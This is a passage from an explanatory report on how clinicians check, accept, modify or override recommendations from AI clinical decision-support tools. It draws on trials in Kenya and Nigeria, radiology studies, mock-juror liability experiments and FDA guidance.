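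Laboratory results were similarly mixed. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the LLM's advice, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 anemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each was positive. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more accurate. Dropping the malaria test that would have been positive was the worker's mistake. The LLM had advised confirming a positive result before treating, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug.

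Abaluck and colleagues then asked whether workers could at least tell good suggestions from bad ones. They used another LLM, GPT-5, to label whether each suggested change would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's and whether the worker followed it.

| Effect of the suggestion | Suggestions per 100 patients | Followed | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 198 | 74 | 37% |
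| Further from it | 132 | 44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 45 | 9 | 19% |
| All | 376 | 127 | 34% |

Workers followed only about a third of the suggestions, but there was little sign that they selected them carefully. They accepted suggestions that moved them away from the physician's plan almost as often as those that moved them toward it. By this measure, 58% of the suggestions they followed were useful, compared with 53% of all suggestions. Among the suggestions they followed, the useful share was highest for advice to patients, at 75%, and lowest for laboratory tests, at 43%.

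Missing information was part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient instead of the worker's, more of its suggested tests matched the physician's plan. Its suggested prescriptions did not clearly improve, and it still made more than one suggestion per patient that departed from the physician's plan. The physician's notes may also have been incomplete, so the experiment can't show how well the LLM would do with everything a physician knows.

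The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard, and matching it doesn't guarantee better care. The workers knew that nobody would act on their plans, and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. More experienced clinicians might choose better among the suggestions, and a newer LLM might make better ones. The study still gives strong reason not to judge AI advice from notes alone, because one group of doctors saw much improvement in the same 59 pairs of plans where the other saw little.

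### When the patient has other priorities

High blood pressure seems to explain much of that disagreement. The LLM often prompted workers to do more about patients' uncontrolled blood pressure, and the academic doctors gave this more credit than the examining physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks. Or the examining physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have thought that the extra treatment would not help with the patients' reason for coming in, was not their priority, or would not work for them over time. The study did not settle which explanation is right.

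Under any of these explanations, the LLM could be correct that the patient's blood pressure was dangerously high. But whether to treat it first depends partly on the patient's goals. Someone who comes in with severe stomach pain and can afford only one medicine may reasonably want the pain treated today.

The woman with atrial fibrillation from the earlier example faces a closer choice. Suppose that in 100 patients like her, a blood thinner would prevent three strokes a year and cause two serious bleeds. If she thinks a stroke and a bleed are equally bad, she should take it. But if her stomach bleed in the spring frightened her so much that she considers another one twice as bad as a stroke, the two bleeds outweigh the three strokes and she should not. Software could predict both rates perfectly and still recommend the wrong plan for her, because the rates do not include how bad she considers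 each outcome.

The clinician has to ask the patient about these priorities. A guess that an elderly patient "wouldn't want all that" is as unreliable as the weaker reasons for departing from a formula, and harder to correct if nobody checks it. Patients need to hear the likely results in plain terms before they can weigh them, and they may change their minds as they get sicker or recover.

A GP who asks the patient still keeps part of the decision. Some of the GPs interviewed by Burns and colleagues dealt with an unwelcome score by sharing the decision with the patient, partly to ease the discomfort of deciding alone. Mrs B can say how she feels about a night in hospital or a small chance of a missed clot, but estimating that chance remains the GP's job.

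For the man with heart failure, the conversation may change the plan more than any likelihood ratio, even though his chance of having sepsis is the same whatever he wants. If he wants every chance of recovery, the doctor has a reason to find him a monitored bed tonight. If he has decided against intensive care and wants above all to go home to his family, antibiotics may still fit his goals, but transfer to another hospital for closer monitoring may not.

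## Accepting, changing or rejecting the recommendation

A clinician may still disagree with a recommendation after checking its sources, looking for gaps and considering whether it suits the patient. The clinician can then follow it, change it or override it (decide not to follow it). How strong a reason the clinician needs to override it depends first on how often the clinician and the AI system are each right.

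### What a disagreement means

Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and a clinician in 75%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The system alone is right in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases, and the clinician alone in 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5%. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system three times out of four.

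The odds are 3 to 1 against the clinician, so an override needs a finding that the system lacked and that is more than three times as likely if the clinician is right as if the system is. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 6 would change the odds to 2 to 1 in the clinician's favor. What the clinician routinely learns from examining patients doesn't count, because the 75% already reflects it.

The odds reverse for a specialist who is right in 95% of cases and a system that is right in 85%. The specialist alone is right in 14.25% of cases and the system alone in 4.25%, so the odds are about 3.4 to 1 in the specialist's favor. In this situation, the specialist needs a special reason to follow the system's recommendation over their own judgment.

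| Clinician | System | Errors | Only the system right | Only the clinician right | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | Independent | 22.5% | 7.5% | 3 to 1 for the system |
| 95% | 85% | Independent | 4.25% | 14.25% | 3.4 to 1 for the clinician |
| 75% | 90% | Partly shared | 17% | 2% | 8.5 to 1 for the system |
| 75% | 60% | Independent | 15% | 30% | 2 to 1 for the clinician |

The third row shows the effect of shared errors, which are common because clinician and system often read the same record and find the same cases hard. Both are assumed to be wrong in 8% of cases, compared with 2.5% if their errors were independent. This difference lowers both columns by 5.5 points, which is a much larger share of the smaller one. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. When the two agree on a yes-or-no question, their answer is right 96% of the time if errors are independent,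 but only 90% of the time in the third row, which is no better than the system alone.

Real physicians show the same pattern. In the CORA study of dermatology questions, physicians were right 70.8% of the time before they saw any advice, and the counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time. When only one of them was right, it was CORA in 171 cases and the physician in 48, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. If their errors had been independent, the ratio would have been 2.9 to 1, and both would have been wrong in about 27 cases instead of the actual 44.

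In the last row of the table, the system's accuracy for this kind of patient is 60% instead of 90%, and the odds favor the clinician. Nobody knows exactly how accurate the system or the clinician is for a given patient, and disagreements tend to arise in hard cases, where both probably do worse than their averages. A department can avoid some of this guesswork by following up its disagreements and counting how often each was right. If the system was right in 28 of 40 disagreements, that is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%.

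The odds show whether the doctor or the system is more likely to be right, but the decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would cause. Suppose a doctor wants to scan for a clot in the lung and the system advises against it. Even if the odds are 3 to 1 that the system is right, the doctor has a 25% chance of being right, which is ample reason to scan. If the system recommends the scan and the doctor wants to cancel it, cancelling at the same odds would be reckless. A doctor needs a much stronger reason to override the system when doing so removes a fairly safe precaution than when it adds one.

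### Options between yes and no

A clinician can accept part of a plan when they object to only one step and the other steps do not depend on it. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the doctor can order the heart ultrasound and thyroid test today and hold the blood thinner until a stomach specialist gives an opinion. Steps that depend on each other have to stay together. If a doctor keeps a new drug but drops the blood test that monitors it, the result is a plan that neither the doctor nor the AI system proposed.

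Partial acceptance does not mean choosing a midpoint between the system's recommendation and the doctor's judgment. If the system recommends a full dose of a drug to treat an infection, and the doctor thinks the patient has no infection, half a dose is wrong whether or not the doctor is right.

A test can help settle a disagreement between a doctor and the system if its result would differ depending on who is right and would arrive before the delay does harm. For example, if the system's answer is gout and the doctor suspects an infected joint, a sample of joint fluid can show crystals, bacteria or both. The test must also be strong enough to change which answer is more likely. If the odds are 3 to 1 against the doctor's answer, a result that doubles the odds in its favor leaves them at 1.5 to 1 against, so the system is still more likely to be right.

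Some of the best tests of an AI recommendation take seconds. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy in Nairobi whose fever and stuffy nose looked like a cold to Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer. Clinical officers train for three years and treat patients without a doctor present. An AI tool flagged the boy's fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri heard a whoosh through a stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

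Clinicians can delay a decision on a recommendation when a short wait is safe and the patient's progress will show whether the system's answer or their own is right. For example, a system may recommend antibiotics for a healthy adult with five days of sinus pain, while the doctor thinks a virus is responsible and expects improvement within days. The doctor can wait, but should set a date for the review, because without one the recommendation can end up rejected without anyone deciding to reject it. The doctor should also say who will do the review and tell the patient which symptoms mean it should happen sooner.

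Consulting a colleague is the best choice when the stakes are high and neither testing nor waiting will settle the question, or when the question lies outside the clinician's field. The colleague's accuracy determines how much their opinion should shift the odds. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that the system is right and the clinician is wrong on a yes-or-no question. If an equally skilled colleague who is right 75% of the time sides with the clinician, the odds become even. If a specialist who is right 95% of the time does so, the odds become about 6 to 1 for the clinician. Both figures assume independent errors, so the colleague should hear the patient's findings before hearing either opinion.

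Clinicians can change a plan more easily before they have told the patient about it. Penda Health, the company that runs the Nairobi clinics, first considered having its AI tool check decisions when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in testing, clinicians had often explained the next steps by then and found it uncomfortable to take them back.

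### How Kenyan clinicians used and ignored advice

The most detailed record of what clinicians do with an LLM's advice in ordinary practice comes from Penda. With the first version of its tool, AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get comments on their notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, but clinicians changed nothing in response in 62%.

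Some of that inaction was reasonable, since 63% of the first notes had no safety concerns. But 547 notes did, and the reviewers judged that the advice reduced risk in only 118 encounters. Clinicians followed potentially harmful advice more readily. The tool gave such advice in 115 encounters, where the potential harm was mostly minor, and clinicians adopted it fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

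Clinicians at the same clinics therefore relied on the tool too little in some cases and too much in others, and telling them to trust it more or less in general would have fixed one problem while worsening the other. Some mistakes were easy for a local clinician to spot. The tool once interpreted "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it treated an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal in Nairobi, about 1,800 meters above sea level. A clinician could ignore such a comment and still use the rest of the advice.

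The second version of Penda's tool runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes part of the notes. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, and red for a serious concern the clinician has to read before continuing. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

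The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which the notes initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid some of the problems it flagged.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of the second version at 16 Penda clinics. From April to July 2025, 103 clinical officers took part, 52 with the tool and 51 without it. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. The tool ran on GPT-4o and cost about four cents per patient.

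The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription and death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

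The raw rates slightly favor working without the tool and the adjusted ratio favors using it, probably because the two groups worked in different clinics. The researchers randomized officers, not clinics, and the balance within each clinic varied widely. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted figure takes account of differences among clinics and officers. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

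| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic A** | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| **Clinic B** | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| **Both** | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and differences among individual officers may also have contributed to it.

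The estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The notes improved more clearly. In 2,000 records that the experts reviewed, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Some of this may reflect better writing rather than better care, because the tool comments on notes. In the Nigerian study, doctors who read the notes saw improvement that the physicians who examined the patients did not. The trial found no significant change in antibiotic use for fever, in malaria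 prescribing, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups.

Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths during the trial to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Why experts faulted most responses to urgent alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice in 918 of them (about 92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But it judged the officer's response justified in only 284 (28%). Taken alone, that second figure might suggest that officers made reckless decisions in nearly three-quarters of cases. The trial's flow diagram gives a more specific explanation:

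| Officer's response | Safe advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe advice | All | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed fully** | 180 | 6 | 9 | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| **Followed partly** | 532 | 25 | 16 | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| **Not followed** | 206 | 9 | 17 | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| **Total** | 918 | 40 | 42 | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

The experts nearly always approved when officers followed the advice fully, but officers did so for only a fifth of the alerts. Most often they followed only part of the advice, which the experts rarely accepted. The figure is low mainly because officers relied too little on safe advice.

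Officers showed only a limited ability to tell safe alerts from unsafe ones. They rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts and 22% of the safe ones, but fully followed about a fifth of each. These comparisons are rough because only 42 alerts were unsafe.

The experts may also have been too strict about partial acceptance. Officers partly followed 70% of the advice rated "mostly" safe and 47% of the advice rated "definitely" safe, which would make sense if some of them were dropping the weaker parts. An officer may also have left out a test because the patient could not afford it, and the experts could not have known this unless the notes mentioned it. Still, officers made only partial changes after 234 of the 494 definitely safe alerts and no changes after 130, so in these cases they probably did leave out steps their patients needed.

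### Underused advice among radiologists and physicians

Radiologists underuse advice too. Agarwal and Salz had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The standard was the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants by AUROC, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average deviation from the standard by 4%.

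The researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each kind of evidence, where 1 is the correct weight. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction 0.26. Each weight is an exponent on the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds of disease, so a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8 (10^0.26).

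These radiologists sometimes did worse with the AI than without it. They gave its predictions too little weight, but underweighting good advice would still have left them slightly better off than having none. They did worse because they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. The predictions helped when they showed with high confidence that a finding was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. These two effects roughly canceled out.

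An older trial, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues in 2024, had a similar result. Physicians with GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than those without it and well below GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* puts the adjusted difference between the physician groups at 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. Goh's team suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is now mainly of historical interest.

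Physicians can change their minds when the advice is specific. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain and asked four multiple-choice questions. Before seeing GPT-4's advice, only 12% correctly answered the question about urgency by choosing to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. After the advice, accuracy across the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. The study used a single case and had no control group that reconsidered its answers without AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomized trial with 92 physicians, also found higher scores with GPT-4 on open-ended questions about what to do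 for a patient.

### Checking every case or dividing them

Most official guidance gives clinicians the final check on an AI's recommendations. The alternative is to divide the cases, so that the AI decides some alone and clinicians decide the rest, often without seeing the AI's advice.

An invented example shows why dividing cases between an AI system and a radiologist could work. The AI is confident about 60 of 100 X-rays and gets 58 of those right, while the radiologist would get 54. On the other 40, the AI would get 26 right and the radiologist 32. The AI alone would get 84 right and the radiologist alone 86, but together they would get 90 if the AI decided the first group and the radiologist the second. The radiologist wouldn't have to weigh the AI's prediction against their own opinion, so they couldn't underweight it or count the same evidence twice.

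Agarwal and Salz used their results to calculate the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI for one common X-ray finding. If missing the finding was very harmful, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they would work without the AI's prediction. Even in cases where its predictions helped radiologists, the AI did better alone. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with AI assistance.

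*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes when an AI system's advice helps a person and when it does harm. If the two use mostly different evidence, the advice helps even a person who wrongly treats all of it as new. With a moderate overlap, advice from a strong system helps, but advice from a weak one does harm. When nearly all the evidence overlaps, it is always best for either the person or the AI to work alone. In all three situations, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it. These conclusions assume that people keep counting shared evidence twice.

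People who want clinicians to keep checking AI recommendations can cite some of the same evidence. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved the radiologists' readings, and they did better than the AI when it was unsure. In the Kenyan trial, officers rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe red alerts, which a system acting alone would have carried out. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, an early evaluation in rural Kenya, experts rated 75% of a tool's recommendations correct and 15% partly correct, leaving one in ten that a clinician needed to stop. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon not involved in the Penda trial, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm and that "oversight has to stay active".

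Assigning each case to either the doctor or the AI system also loses the benefit of combining their evidence. Suppose a treatable disease affects 1 in 1,000 patients, and treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 9%. The doctor's findings multiply a patient's odds of having the disease by 20, and independent evidence that only the system has multiplies them by 20 again. With only one set of evidence, the estimated chance would be 2% and the patient would go untreated. With both, it would be 29%, which is high enough to treat.

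The gap between physicians using AI and AI alone may also depend on the tool's design, since the gap was not significant with the customized GPT-4 that Everett and colleagues tested. Rajpurkar proposes showing advice selectively. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that error rates fell by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident.

The case for dividing cases between AI and clinicians is strongest for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of image, where a hospital can measure how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. Even there, the radiologist results were calculated from old X-rays, not observed in a hospital that divided its cases. Agarwal and Salz say it is an open question whether these results apply to generative AI. When an AI drafts a management plan, the fact it lacks is often something the patient has told only the clinician,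 and its confidence doesn't reflect that gap. Clinicians should keep checking such plans for now, although the Kenyan alerts show that a checker can discard a lot of good advice.

Penda's tool also shows that software can check clinicians' plans. The officers made their own plans, using what they knew about the patient, and the software checked for mistakes and interrupted them only when it found a concern. They still had to decide how to respond to each alert, and a department that adopts this arrangement should review the alerts its clinicians reject as well as those they follow.

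## Recording the decision and answering for it

Unless someone records the AI system's advice and the clinician's response, a department can't review which advice its clinicians follow and which they reject. The next doctor can also use the record to see why the patient is getting one treatment rather than another. If the patient later sues, the record may be the best evidence of what the clinician knew at the time.

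### What to write down

A useful record contains five things:

- what the system recommended, and which version of the software produced it
- what the clinician checked
- the facts about the patient that decided the matter, especially any the system lacked
- what the clinician did, including a decision to do nothing
- when someone will review the decision, who that is, and what should make them do it sooner

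Software can and should save its output, version and inputs, because an LLM may later answer the same question differently. The clinician then has to write down only what the software can't record.

For the man with heart failure whose sepsis alert fired at 2 a.m., a note that rejects part of the recommendation might read:

> 02:25. Sepsis alert (ward model, version 2) recommends antibiotics and 2 L IV fluid over 3 hours. I examined him. He has violent chills and his chest is clear. BP 92/58 is usual for him (clinic letter, May). Blood cultures have been taken and antibiotics given. The 2 L fluid was NOT given because he has advanced heart failure and is at risk of fluid on the lungs. I am giving 250 mL, then will listen to his chest. I explained this to him and his daughter. I will review at 03:15, or sooner if he is more breathless or his systolic BP falls below 85.

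Acceptances need a record too, because a clinician who checked a plan and one who merely clicked on it leave the same trace. Suppose software recommends the usual dose of apixaban for the woman with atrial fibrillation:

> June 14. The drafting tool (version 4.2) recommends apixaban 5 mg twice daily. I checked the US prescribing information. The lower dose requires two of three criteria, and she meets only the creatinine one (creatinine 1.6; age 68, weight 70 kg). The tool did not have the record of her stomach bleed in March. Dr. Lin (stomach specialist) says the ulcer has healed and she can start apixaban. She has stopped ibuprofen. We discussed the stroke and bleeding risks, and she wants to go ahead. She started apixaban today. I will check her blood count and kidney function on July 12.

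Writing only "AI plan reviewed and agreed" would be quicker, but a reader couldn't tell whether the doctor had noticed the missing bleed. Detailed notes take a minute or two each, so they make sense for the eight doses and referrals in the invented clinic's day, but not for all 40 recommendations. An automatic log is enough for most of the rest.

### Override codes

In many systems, a clinician who overrides an alert is prompted to pick a reason from a menu. One override is little evidence about the rule behind the alert, but the reasons for a few hundred can show why the alert is failing. Suppose the alert about clarithromycin and simvastatin fires 400 times in three months, and prescribers override it 350 times. If 280 of them choose "patient no longer takes this drug", the rule is sound but the medication lists are out of date. If 280 choose "statin already paused", the software should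 check for a pause before showing the alert.

These figures are worthless if prescribers pick whichever reason dismisses the alert fastest, which is likely when the menu is compulsory, long and the same for every alert. A hospital can test for this by changing the order of the reasons for a month. If prescribers choose "benefit outweighs risk" for 70% of overrides when it is at the top of the menu and 15% when it is at the bottom, its position explains most of its use. The hospital can also check 20 of the recorded reasons against the patients' records.

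Staff are more likely to answer honestly when the menu offers three or four reasons written for the particular alert, and when they can skip the question for minor alerts. They also need to hear when their answers led to a change, or they will stop answering carefully. Even an honest answer records only why the clinician disagreed. It doesn't show whether the clinician was right, and the Kenyan experts accepted few of the refusals they reviewed.

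### Telling the patient

Patients don't need to hear about every drug alert a doctor dismisses. A doctor's disagreement with the software is worth mentioning when it leaves real doubt about what to do, or when the patient might prefer the software's option. The doctor can then explain what the software recommended, why they disagree, how sure they are, and when the patient should come back.

A GP might tell a breathless patient: "The software suggests a scan for a clot in your lung. I think your anemia explains the breathlessness, and I'd put the chance of a clot at about 1 in 100. We can scan you today if you'd rather be certain. If you don't have the scan and you get chest pain or feel worse, go to the emergency department at once."

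It may help to tell patients how often the system is right. Michael Bernstein, a Brown University psychologist who studies how people judge doctors who use AI, says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that patients may have unrealistically high expectations of AI. A patient who hears only that "the computer flagged sepsis" may be frightened by what is usually a false alarm. The doctor should also tell the patient when the software changed the doctor's mind, because the patient may otherwise think the doctor's original opinion matched the software's result.

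### How mock jurors judged missed findings

Bernstein's team has tested what happens when such a disagreement ends in a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) summarizes the research, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In one of the two invented cases, a radiologist misses a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist misses a lung cancer and the patient dies.

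In *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, Xi and Shroff (2025) recruited 1,334 US adults and randomly varied what they read about AI. Each participant answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
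|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed it; error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when an AI system had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained little protection, since the differences from the cases without AI could easily be due to chance.

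The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls clear that contain the abnormality, which the researchers set at 1%. The fall from 50% to 34% in the brain bleed case is large, but the smaller fall in the lung case may be chance. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that error rates correct this. A 1% rate could also make the AI seem reliable, and jurors may have reasoned that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

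A fifth group read that the AI had found the abnormality but that half of its positive findings were false alarms. Bernstein told AJMC that people who knew the error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with the AI. This rate is 100% minus the positive predictive value, so a hospital that has tested its own system already has it. For a sepsis alert that is right 13% of the time, the rate is 87%. A clinician's lawyer would much rather get that figure from a routine audit than try to calculate it after a patient has died.

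The participants read a short summary, while real jurors hear days of evidence, including experts from both sides, and then deliberate. In every case, the radiologist also turned out to be wrong. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often doctors would lose in court, but the comparisons between groups are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to the versions they read.

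### Reading the scan twice

A companion study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 suggests that the order of work also matters to jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 mock jurors read about the same missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. In both, the radiologist wrongly overruled the AI.

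Carey reports in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that 74.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff after the single reading and 52.9% after the double reading. The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study's version without AI, so a first independent reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. The study did not examine why, but jurors may have been rewarding visible effort rather than accuracy. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing AI output rarely changed their minds afterward, so a second look may do more to reassure jurors than to help patients.

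It also takes time, and Bernstein told AJMC that each practice has to weigh this against its legal risk. Virtual Radiologic, a US company whose radiologists read scans remotely, spends the extra time only when the AI and the radiologist disagree. Carey reports that the company runs the AI after the radiologist has signed the report. If the AI's result differs from the report on a critical finding, a second radiologist looks at the case and sends it back to the first, who decides whether to amend the report.

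A clinician who forms a view first should record it and the time before opening the AI's output. Otherwise there will be no evidence that the clinician formed that view independently.

### When the advice departs from standard care

Radiologists in these studies missed something that was there. Doctors choosing a treatment have a different legal worry, that they will be blamed for leaving standard care if they follow unusual advice from an AI system. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on the US public. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion carries great weight, so physicians' views matter there much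 as jurors' views do in the United States.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard one, and her doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less blame. The table groups the newer results by the treatment she received.

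| Treatment given | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

All three groups rated the same treatment as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, although two of the six differences could easily be due to chance. A doctor who received nonstandard advice gained no clear protection by rejecting it. Every group gave its lowest ratings to doctors who rejected standard advice and gave a nonstandard treatment. A doctor who plans to do that needs a strong reason and a good note.

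The penalty for rejecting standard advice may be shrinking. Among Americans it was 1.9 points in the 2020 data and 0.7 points in the 2023 survey. Both experiments used one cancer case, and real judgments could differ with the treatment or the urgency.

However, Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, argues in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that following AI advice that departs from standard care can put a doctor at legal risk. He has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, so courts have had little chance to show whether he or the survey participants are right.

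### The pull toward extra tests

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI flag may end up in court, but one who orders a follow-up scan for a false alarm almost never will, because the harm is a bill, some radiation and a week of worry. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's coauthors, told Penn State that this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients and everyone who pays for health care bear the cost.

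Suppose a radiologist rechecks a flagged spot and estimates a 0.5% chance of cancer. If a follow-up scan does more good than harm only when the chance is above 2%, the patient is better off without it. A radiologist worried about facing a jury may order the scan anyway, and 200 such patients would have to be scanned to find one cancer.

Clinicians in other specialties feel the same pressure. The Cornish GPs described ordering tests to protect themselves after an unwelcome score, and psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about being liable if they disagreed with a suicide-risk flag.

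A clear note makes it easier for a radiologist to resist ordering a follow-up test out of fear. The radiologist can record the second look, the features that make cancer unlikely, the AI's false-alarm rate and the date of any later scan. The note won't prevent a lawsuit, but it gives a jury something to consider besides the fact that the AI was right. A department can also track the number of follow-up tests per 100 flags and the share that find disease. If the number of tests rises while the share that find disease falls, radiologists may be ordering them out of fear.

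### What US and EU rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software, not the clinician's decision. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated January 29, explains which decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the agency's device rules. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
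2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the software's purpose and intended patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

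Its care-pathway example covers software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. Such software can avoid device enforcement if a professional reviews the recommendation, but software that recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury stays under FDA oversight. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alert that recommends immediate treatment would also stay under FDA oversight.

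The fourth criterion requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Physicians in the CORA study could read the cited passages but still sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. Software that meets all four criteria can reach a hospital without FDA review, which leaves the hospital's own tests and the clinician's checks as the main safeguards. The guidance is a nonbinding interpretation of a binding law.

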